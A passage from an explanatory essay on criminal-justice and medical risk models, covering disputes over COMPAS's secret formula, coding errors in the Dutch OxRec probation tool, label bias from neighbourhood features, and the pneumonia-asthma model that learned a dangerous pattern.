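Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) continue the dispute in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, using ProPublica's data to compare Black defendants with others who had similar characteristics. They estimate that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher, and they attribute the difference to race. They reweight or match people until the groups look alike, which avoids the problem with the age bands but can balance only the characteristics in the data. The documented formula has no race term, so the effect would have to come through other items, and the answers about work, education and drugs are missing here too. Their estimate is good evidence that scores differ between people whose recorded characteristics are otherwise similar, but weak evidence about what causes the difference.

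### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a reply to Rudin and colleagues. The rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), quotes the company's main objections and responds to them.

Northpointe said that Rudin and colleagues had based the age curve on an informal description that they mistook for a technical one. It said the guide was written for practitioners and wasn't meant to explain how the software transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues objected, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They suggested that the correct version would replace age with some secret function of age. The company didn't confirm this outright, but its defence makes sense only if the software may transform age before using it. This is probably the best support for the curve, since only the company and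 its customers can check the formula.

The company also objected to the claim that its scores use 137 variables, and Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses no more than 26.

To check their curve, Rudin and colleagues had tried to predict the remainder with and without age. Age hardly helped, which suggested that they had removed its whole effect. Northpointe also pointed out that the models supposedly without age still included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because a model can estimate someone's current age from their age at first arrest, so adding current age would make little difference even if some of its effect remained.

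The most damaging objection came from Northpointe, which said that Rudin and colleagues had measured criminal history by counting charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin's team repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest scores formed a clearer edge, as they would if criminal history had a definite weight. The team now thought that they might be able to recover that weight with cleaner records. Stevenson and Slobogin's results also suggest that criminal history matters, since adding the number of prior arrests to age raised the share of variation explained from 57% to 68%. The claim that criminal history hardly matters is therefore much less secure than the claim that the age term is curved.

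Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues answered that defendants do not, although they welcomed the company's efforts to publish the model under a patent. They also warned that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States. A steep penalty for youth may have been accurate when the company developed the score and may be less accurate now, but outsiders can't easily check the age curve against new data because it is secret.

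### Many formulas fit the same scores

Even with every item on record, the scores might not settle what the formula is. Among people whose first arrest is their current one, current age and age at first arrest are equal. The formulas

−0.03 × age − 0.02 × age at first arrest

and

−0.01 × age − 0.04 × age at first arrest

give each of these people exactly the same score. The lowest scores reveal only that the two weights add up to −0.05. To separate them, a researcher needs people with earlier first arrests, and those people usually have points for other items as well.

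Most features overlap less completely than this, so different formulas give scores that are similar but not identical. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a way to measure how much room this leaves. They start with a single model and shuffle one or more of its features between people, so that one defendant gets another's race, for example. The shuffled feature no longer carries any information about the outcome. The model's reliance on it is

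reliance = error after shuffling ÷ error before shuffling

A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues then consider every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest reliance among them.

They applied this to flexible models that predict COMPAS scores in Broward County. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00, for a model that gets no benefit from either feature, to 1.56, for a model whose error rises by 56% when the two are shuffled. Both models are nearly as accurate as the best available, so a researcher who fits one model and finds a large effect of race, or none at all, may have learned more about that model than about COMPAS.

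Fisher and colleagues conclude that race, sex and unrecorded proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on an assumption outsiders can't test, that at least one of the accurate models relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS does. The range also doesn't separate reliance on race from reliance on sex.

Equally accurate predictors can rely on different things, as the online workers and COMPAS did. So although Dressel and Farid's formula, which uses only age and prior convictions, is about as accurate as COMPAS, this doesn't show that COMPAS relies only on those two features.

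Stevenson and Slobogin's regression on age and prior arrests is better evidence about the formula, because it predicts the COMPAS score itself. It accounts for 68% of the variation in the violence score. The remaining 32% must come from other questionnaire items, a different way of combining age and prior arrests, or mistakes in the records. Dressel and Farid's result does suggest that the other items add little accuracy, at least in this county. Rudin and colleagues therefore ask whether a company should collect information as private as whether a defendant's mother has ever been arrested.

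### Does the score predict rearrest better than youth?

Since outsiders can't recover the formula, another approach is to test what the scores predict well. In psychology, a questionnaire for depression has "discriminant validity" if it measures depression and not some related condition, such as anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for risk scores and other predictive models. A score passes if it predicts its intended outcome better than an "impermissible" outcome, one it is not supposed to predict.

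For COMPAS, the intended outcome was rearrest within two years. Coston tried two impermissible outcomes: being under 25 and being Black. The point of the age test was not that a score should ignore age, but that it should do more than pick out young people. The test has three main steps:

- Using data set aside for the purpose, convert each COMPAS score into a probability of rearrest and, separately, into a probability of being under 25.
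- For each remaining defendant, measure the error of both probabilities and subtract one from the other.
- Test whether the errors for rearrest are lower by more than chance would explain.

The test assumes that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as it predicts rearrest, and the score passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. COMPAS failed for age, with a p-value of about 1.00. It also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255, because with two tests the smaller p-value had to be 0.025 or lower. It would have passed if race had been the only test.

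Coston treats both results as inconclusive. A score can fail to pass either because it really is better at predicting the wrong thing or because there is too little data to tell.

Another problem with the age result is that a score carrying no information could produce it too. Suppose 20% of defendants are under 25, 46% have a new arrest, and a coin toss replaces COMPAS. The best prediction for every defendant is then a 20% chance of being under 25, with an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and a 46% chance of rearrest, with an error of 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25. The coin appears to predict youth better than rearrest only because youth is less common. With enough defendants, the coin would get a p-value close to 1, as COMPAS did.

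Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes are won't distort the comparison, but this doesn't remove the distortion. For example, Coston's model of law school grades was barely better than chance at telling applicants with high family incomes from the rest, yet for 92% of applicants its error was lower for income than for grades. Only 8% of applicants had high incomes. The race result for COMPAS is more informative because about half of the defendants in ProPublica's data were Black and nearly half had a new arrest.

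A simpler measure avoids this difficulty. If someone picks one defendant with a new arrest and one without, the one with the arrest has the higher COMPAS score about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. By the same measure, a defendant under 25 scores higher than an older one 69% of the time, and a Black defendant scores higher than one who is not Black 68% of the time. Random scores would give 50% in each case, however common the outcome. The score therefore picks out young defendants, or Black defendants, almost as well as it picks out those the police will arrest again. Coston warns against reading much into small gaps between such figures, since they may be due to chance.

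Passing the test would not have shown much either, because rearrest is only a proxy for crime and the police arrest people from some groups more readily than others. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the county uses COMPAS to help decide who stays there.

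## OxRec: wrong formulas and neighbourhood scores in Dutch probation

Researchers had to work backwards from COMPAS's scores because its formula is secret. OxRec, which Dutch probation workers used from 2018 to 2026, has a formula that anyone can read in a scientific journal, but nobody noticed for seven years that the probation service's software applied it incorrectly.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), found the mistakes by comparing the program code with the published formula. They were faults in coding and design rather than patterns a model had learned from data. But the people who read the scores every day saw only a percentage, so they were in much the same position as someone who might spot a strange learned pattern.

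### From thirteen answers to a percentage

Researchers at Oxford published OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2016, after fitting it to the records of 37,100 people who had left Swedish prisons in the 2000s. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Probation workers filled it in about 44,000 times a year, mostly to advise prosecutors and judges.

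The software gives the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two years. It also sorts people into risk categories. For general reoffending within two years, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high.

Each answer adds something to a total score or takes something away. Drug misuse, for instance, should add 0.571 to the score for general reoffending. A second formula turns the total into a percentage. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, published the Dutch version after testing OxRec on 15,401 people from the Netherlands. For any new offence within two years it is:

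risk = 1 − S^exp(c × (score − 0.039))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the inner bracket is zero, the risk is simply 1 − S. The constant c sets how strongly the score affects the risk. Prisoners and non-prisoners have their own constants:

| | S | c | Risk when the bracket is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| Non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

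The formula for prisoners gives higher risks because a larger share of them reoffended. In the Dutch data, 44% of prisoners and 28% of non-prisoners reoffended within two years.

### Swapped formulas and a wrong weight

The software applied the prisoners' formula to non-prisoners and vice versa. It also added 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571. The version history shows that both mistakes were there from the start, in 2018.

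For example, a man on probation who has not been in prison, who misuses drugs, and whose other answers add up to −0.5 should get a score of −0.5 + 0.571, or 0.071. Subtracting 0.039 leaves 0.032, which the non-prisoners' formula converts to a risk of 44.7%. With the wrong drug weight, his score is 0.012 and his risk is 43.2%. If he didn't misuse drugs, his risk would be 31.7%. The software therefore still treated drug misuse as a serious risk factor, but it added 11.5 percentage points for it instead of 13.

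The swap matters much more. The table also shows a man with the same score who has spent a year in prison.

| | Published formula | Wrong drug weight only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in prison | 44.7% (medium) | 43.2% (medium) | 54.7% (high) |
| A year in prison | 56.5% (high) | 54.7% (high) | 43.2% (medium) |

The two men end up in each other's categories. Both score near the middle of the scale, where the formulas differ a lot. For people with very low scores, swapping the formulas changes the result by only a point or two.

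The software also wrongly counted anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. This happened to be harmless, because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one.

### Two missing features

The original Swedish model also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The probation service left out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the Dutch constitution. The Dutch data didn't include severe mental illness.

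In the Swedish model for general reoffending, migration background had a weight of −0.1275, so immigrants got a lower predicted risk than other prisoners with the same answers. Many people would probably expect the opposite. The reason may be that some immigrants left Sweden and so could not be convicted there again, though this is a guess.

To prevent discrimination, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of this weight instead of removing it. That percentage is the share of Swedish prisoners who were immigrants, and it produces the 0.039 in the formula. Compared with the Swedish weights, this slightly raises the scores of people with a migration background, whom the change was meant to protect, and slightly lowers everyone else's. If the man on probation had a migration background, his risk would be 42.5% with the full weight and 44.7% with the Dutch formula.

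The software scores everyone as if they had no severe mental illness. Probation workers had no way to enter one, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

Fazel and colleagues argue that adding the same constant to everyone's score doesn't matter if the researchers then adjust the formula to match the actual reoffending rate, as they did. This is true of the average prediction, but a person with psychosis still gets the same score as an otherwise identical person without it. The Inspectorate adds that the weights depend on one another because the computer fitted them together, so removing a feature properly requires refitting the whole model.

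### How many people got the wrong category

To estimate the combined effect of these faults, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the software did it.

| Category in the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
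| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. In the others it overestimated the risk by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because its formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike.

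The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the share of wrong assessments at "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. The simulation's figure was 21%, which is closer to a fifth. It is a share of possible combinations rather than of real people, so combinations that hardly anyone has count as much as common ones.

The swap may have made OxRec overestimate the risk for most of the people whose category changed, contrary to the common summary that it underestimated the risk. In the Dutch validation data, 41% of people were non-prisoners, whose scores the swap made too high. Only 13% had spent six months or more in prison, and the swap made their scores too low. Another 45% had served less than six months and got the right formula by accident. If the mix was similar in later years, the swap raised the scores of about three times as many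 people as it lowered. The other faults mostly lowered scores, but usually by much less. The Inspectorate did not check how often the errors occurred in real cases.

The simulation also counts leaving out migration background as an error, although the service had a legal reason to do so. So some of the 21% would remain even if the programmers had made no mistakes.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thinks the Inspectorate exaggerated the problem. In an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel said that a simulation of 100,000 people had found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. This may be correct, but the average difference can be small even when individual errors are large. If half of a group get a risk that is 10 points too high and the other half get one that is 8 points too low,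 the average difference is only 1 point, although every prediction is wrong by at least 8 points. Fazel also said that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness. Such a small share limits the effect on the average, but not the effect on the people who have such an illness.

Fazel blamed the local software for the faulty predictions and said the original developers had no part in it. This is fair for the swapped formulas and the drug weight, but the treatment of the two missing features is part of the formulas that Fazel and colleagues published.

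The Inspectorate also criticises the service for relying on 16-to-24-year-old data from Swedish prisoners, while Fazel says that the developers adapted the model to the Netherlands. Both are partly right, because the researchers estimated S and c from Dutch data but kept the Swedish weights for the individual answers. The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For instance, it counts volunteering and caring for children as work, which the Swedish version did not. Even without the software mistakes, OxRec was less accurate in the Netherlands. A person who reoffended violently had a higher score than one who did not about 68% of the time, compared with about 75% in Sweden.

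### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The wrong percentages looked reasonable. Drug users still scored higher than otherwise identical non-users. A probation worker who saw 54.7% for the man in the example would have had no reason to think it should be 44.7%.

Following up real cases might not have revealed the swap either, depending on what the service measured. Among non-prisoners, the swap changes everyone's percentage but not their order, because both formulas rise with the score. A measure of how well OxRec ranks these people, such as the 68% above, would therefore be the same with either formula. To detect the swap, someone would have had to check whether about 55% of the people with a predicted risk of 55% reoffended. An individual probation worker can't do this, because it takes two years of follow-up and a large group of people.

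The probation service had the records to do this but did not test OxRec again after introducing it. The test it had commissioned beforehand could not reveal mistakes in the program the service later used, because Fazel's team ran the formula in their own statistical software. The Inspectorate also found too few software tests and no single person or body responsible for the algorithms.

Training encouraged probation workers to trust the result. An internal podcast told them that their own judgment without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. This seems too harsh, since even the untrained online workers who judged the Florida defendants did better than chance. When OxRec rated the risk "low" but the worker thought it was "medium", the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two below the threshold, and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly. But because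 the formula was wrong, a difference of one or two points meant very little.

The service's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, says there is always "meaningful human intervention". Workers could depart from OxRec's result if they gave reasons. But the software showed them the result immediately before asking for their own judgment, and did not show which characteristics had contributed most to it. Their final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. This doesn't prove that they copied it, because they may often have reached the same category from the same facts. Some of the five workers the Inspectorate interviewed said that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and that it could be decisive in doubtful cases.

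Publishing the formula may have given people false confidence. Critics could use it to examine the choice of features, as the law professor Gijs van Dijck did in 2020, but nobody outside the service could see from the journal article what the software was doing.

One careful test would have revealed the faults. Someone could have entered two invented clients, both non-prisoners with a score of −0.5 from their other answers, one with a drug problem and one without. The published formula gives 44.7% for the client with a drug problem and 31.7% for the other, but the software would have shown 54.7% and 39.9%. The faults were very hard to find in ordinary use because two real people usually differ in several ways at once, and nobody knows the correct percentage for either without doing the calculation.

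### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the three probation organisations in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's findings came out. The Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament in a letter, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that probation workers would keep assessing risk with a structured questionnaire, and that measures such as a second look by a colleague would replace OxRec. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the code and making the other improvements.

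The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody can now establish whether they changed any advice or sentences, because there is no way to reconstruct what a probation worker would have concluded from a different percentage. In March the government told parliament that it knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly harsh sentence. Given the ministry's explanation, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none. The government promised a progress report in autumn 2026.

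### Neighbourhood and income

Correcting the code doesn't settle whether OxRec should use a person's neighbourhood and income at all. The neighbourhood score combines five statistics about a postcode into a measure of deprivation. Van Dijck argued that, like other postcode data, it could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service answered that OxRec has no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible said the score selects people by social and economic status. Neither reply shows that the score isn't also a proxy for ethnicity.

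The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its guidelines allow a risk tool to use such features only on strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and had never compared OxRec with a version that left the two features out.

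To reassure critics, the service had also said that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. A score with that small an effect probably doesn't improve the predictions much, which makes it harder to justify. There is no similar figure for income.

In its answers to a member of parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the government confirms that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending. It also accepts that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic, and that a statistical difference between groups isn't automatically discrimination. The probation service will remove a feature only if it leads to an unjustified distinction between people.

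This legal position is reasonable, but it doesn't account for a problem with the data. Fazel and colleagues counted someone as reoffending if a court convicted them again, so the label depends on the police and the courts as well as on the person's behaviour. A feature can improve predictions of new arrests or convictions and still make predictions of crime worse.

### When extra information makes a prediction worse

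Many developers give a model every feature they have, assuming that useless ones will do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines models that predict arrest and shows that this assumption can fail when the label is only a proxy.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 occasional offenders, who commit one offence a year, and 1,000 frequent offenders, who commit four. Each person's rate of offending stays the same from year to year. The police make arrests for 50% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. A developer looks at everyone arrested exactly once last year and predicts who will be arrested again this year.

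| People with exactly one arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional offenders | 500 | 200 |
| Frequent offenders | 250 | 410 |
| Share with a new arrest this year | 65% | 46% |
| Average number of offences this year | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A frequent offender in the heavily policed neighbourhood usually has more than one arrest, so most people there with a single arrest are occasional offenders. In the other neighbourhood, someone with a single arrest is more likely to have committed four offences and been arrested for only one. Among people with the same record, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood therefore commit fewer offences, even though the police rearrest more of them.

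If the neighbourhood score is left out, the model gives all these people the same risk of rearrest, 56%. With the score included, it correctly predicts 65% in one place and 46% in the other. This improves its predictions of arrest, but the ranking is now backwards for a judge who wants to know who will commit more crimes.

The general rule follows from a little algebra. Call the true outcome y and the prediction without the neighbourhood f. Adding the neighbourhood changes the prediction by some amount d, so that it becomes f + d. In the example, d is about +8 percentage points in the heavily policed neighbourhood and −10 in the other. The squared error for one person changes by

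(y − f − d)² − (y − f)² = d² − 2d(y − f)

Among people who are alike on the other features, f is the same for everyone and d averages zero. The average of d(y − f) in such a group is therefore the covariance of d and y, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Averaging over everyone gives:

change in error = average of d² − 2 × average covariance of d and y

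The first term is positive whenever the neighbourhood changes any predictions. If the covariance is zero or negative, the second term can't offset the first, and adding the neighbourhood makes the predictions of y worse.

The model was trained on arrests, so d is higher in neighbourhoods where arrests are more likely. This leads to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule of dropping a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with arrest and with crime have opposite signs. The simple version of the rule assumes that the feature shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the values of the other features.

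Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but they aren't necessary. The formula shows that a feature can also do harm when both correlations are positive, if the covariance is less than half the average of d². This happens when the neighbourhood predicts arrests strongly but crime only weakly.

### Real arrests and simulated crimes

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

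The rearrests were real, but nobody knows which of these people actually committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated that part. They assumed that the chance of a new offence depends on

−1 − 0.01 × age + 0.5 × past arrests + ρ × (1 if the arrest was in a high-policing area, otherwise 0)

and used a standard formula, the logistic function, to convert the result into a probability. The number ρ (rho) says whether people in high-policing areas are more or less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of a new offence is 43% outside these areas. Inside them it is 21% if ρ is −1, and 67% if ρ is +1.

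The researchers then tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and tested how well each model ranked people by their simulated offending. Including the neighbourhood made the ranking worse when ρ was negative and improved it only when ρ was sufficiently positive.

The experiment cannot show which model would work better in that county, because the answer depends on ρ, and the researchers chose its value. It does show that a developer has to make an assumption about ρ, because the records can be used to measure how neighbourhood correlates with rearrest but not with crime. There is some evidence that enforcement varies by place. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. But people in heavily policed areas might also commit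 more crime than others with the same record, in which case ρ would be positive.

Their other example, from health care, is stronger evidence because it includes a fairly direct measure of the true outcome. American health systems use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although cost is only a proxy for need. The researchers trained one model on 150 features and another on the 128 that remained after they removed past costs and demographic information such as race. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to have lower medical costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers used artificial data with roughly the same statistical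 relationships as the original records.

Nobody has published such a comparison for OxRec's neighbourhood score. The score measures deprivation rather than policing, so it isn't clear that the two correlations have opposite signs. They would if Dutch police and courts were more likely to catch and convict people from poor areas, and if those people behaved much like others with the same record. If deprivation itself leads to more crime, the score may be useful. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers who can't observe the true outcome for everyone measure it for a smaller group, or test the model under a range of plausible assumptions. The probation service could run such tests before it starts using OxRec again.

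## Pneumonia and asthma: a wrong rule found by reading the model

OxRec gave wrong percentages because its programmers made mistakes, but a model can also be dangerous when its code is correct and its records are accurate. In the 1990s, models trained on American hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that used this pattern to decide which patients to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

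*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) is the main source for this story. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, and two decades later he and his colleagues reanalyzed the project's records with a more accurate kind of readable model.

### Choosing patients to treat at home

The goal of the project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, was to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) tested eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults in 78 hospitals. The 46 features included age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died.

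One of the methods produced if-then rules, such as one that labels a patient high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60 (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The project's doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive, so the researchers counted a death among "low risk" patients as a worse error than a survivor among "high risk" ones. When they counted it as 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 held-out patients low risk. Of those, 15 died, which met the target.

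According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned, from one of the project's datasets, that asthma means lower risk. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, but the pattern is fairly certain, because the newer model learned it again from the same 14,199 records. The explanation is less certain, since Caruana's team gives no figures on intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was mild, in which case the asthma patients in the records were less ill to begin with.

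### A good forecast and a bad instruction

Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward. The death rates in this table are invented.

| | Usual hospital care | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% (intensive care) | 20% |
| No asthma | 11% (ordinary ward) | 14% |

The hospital's records contain only the first column, so a model trained on them predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for those without. If 1,000 people with asthma arrive the following year and the hospital treats them as before, about 50 will die, as the model predicts, and testing on held-out data would not reveal a problem.

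Suppose the hospital needs to free 1,000 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk. These are the people with asthma, and 200 of them die instead of 50. If it had sent home 1,000 people without asthma, 140 would have died instead of 110. To choose well, the hospital needs to know how much going home raises each group's risk of death. That is the difference between the two columns, which is 15 percentage points for people with asthma and 3 for everyone else.

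The pattern is counterintuitive, but if the intensive care explanation is right, a statistician wouldn't call it spurious, because asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. The pattern would keep predicting well as long as doctors treated asthma as an emergency, and would fail only once the hospital acted on it.

The researchers knew their data carried this kind of risk. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that training a model only on hospital patients means assuming that those at low risk in hospital would be no worse off at home. Cooper and colleagues stated much the same assumption and noted that the ideal test, sending patients home at random, would be unethical. The doctors' 99% target didn't help, because the "low risk" patients who survived had all had hospital care. These warnings were sound, but unlike the asthma rule, they didn't identify any patients for whom the assumption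 was false.

### Six hundred weights

The project also trained a neural network with about 600 weights. Each of its eight intermediate units took a weighted sum of all the features and passed it through a curved function. A final unit combined the eight results into a predicted risk of death.

No single number in such a network gives the effect of asthma. Asthma has a separate weight for each intermediate unit, and its effect depends on the patient's other features, so asthma could lower the predicted risk for one person and raise it for another. Someone could check for a problem by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell, but they would have to think of testing asthma first.

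Caruana and colleagues say the project's members assumed the network had also learned the asthma rule, since it was more accurate than the rule learner and used the same data. The members could have corrected this, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients. They decided against using the network because they didn't know what else might be wrong with it. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that they were at low risk.

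Removing the feature might not have worked well either. The records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained network could have used these as proxies for asthma.

The researchers chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. This model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

### One curve for each feature

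A single weight is too crude for many features. A body temperature of 41°C is dangerous and so is one of 33°C, but a weight can only make risk rise or fall steadily with temperature. The model that Caruana's team used in 2015 gives each feature a curve instead, and adds a few terms for pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that a person can look at on a graph, and each g is a grid of colours showing the effect of two features together. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the "curve" is only two values. A standard formula then turns the total into a probability:

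probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))

The computer builds the curves from many small decision trees, which split patients at cutoffs such as age 67. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error. The final pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pairs.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value along the bottom and reads off how much it adds or subtracts. The baseline is about −2.2, for a risk of 10%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all the other terms are zero, this gives:

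| Patient | Risk score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| No term above or below zero | −2.2 | 10% |
| Aged 40 | −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47 | 8% |
| Aged 86 | −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 14% |
| Aged 86, fever above 41.5°C | −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85 | 30% |

The asthma term is negative, as it was in the 1990s. An expert can set it to zero or replace it with a positive number without changing the other curves. This is safer than deleting the feature and retraining, which would let the curve for wheezing absorb part of the asthma effect.

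Choosing the new number is harder than seeing that the old one is wrong. With the invented death rates above, the model would learn that asthma lowers the risk score by 0.85, but for patients at home, asthma should raise the score by 0.43. Setting the term to zero would give people with asthma the same predicted risk as everyone else, which is still too low for someone about to go home. The correct number has to come from medical knowledge or other data, because the hospital's records contain no patients with asthma who went home.

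### Other strange curves

Reading the rest of the model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, were treated earlier or more aggressively, and they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. Researchers on the original project had not recognised either problem, although some of their models were readable.

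The curve for heart rate was high at both ends, and no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients because the people who compiled the database had entered a zero whenever a measurement was normal or missing. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. This pattern could mislead a hospital that started testing everyone.

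The age curve was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana's team suggests that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They think the jump at 86 might come from doctors treating the very old differently, but say it could also be an accident of fitting. Explanations like these are easy to invent, as with the employees' web browsers, so it is better to check a jump against other records.

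### What readability cost in accuracy

Caruana's team compared the models by how often a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, a measure known as AUC. They also tested the method on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
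| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The curves were at least as accurate as the black-box models on pneumonia and about as accurate as the best of them on readmission. The table leaves out the 1990s neural network, but Caruana's team puts its advantage over logistic regression at about 0.02, which would make it about as accurate as the curves.

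Safety required only a small sacrifice of accuracy on these records, though people often tell the asthma story as if the sacrifice were large. The 1997 paper found that all eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other, and estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another method would typically take hundreds of thousands of patients.

The loss of accuracy was larger on the project's other dataset, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe this dataset in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. It covers 2,287 people, some treated in hospital and some at home. They counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, along with deaths. This should make the asthma problem less serious, since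 a patient saved by intensive care doesn't always count as a success, but it doesn't remove the problem, because doctors still chose who went home.

*Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* (2022) found that a rule-based model predicted pneumonia patients' readmissions about as well as black-box models overall, but boosted trees were better at predicting readmissions for pneumonia itself.

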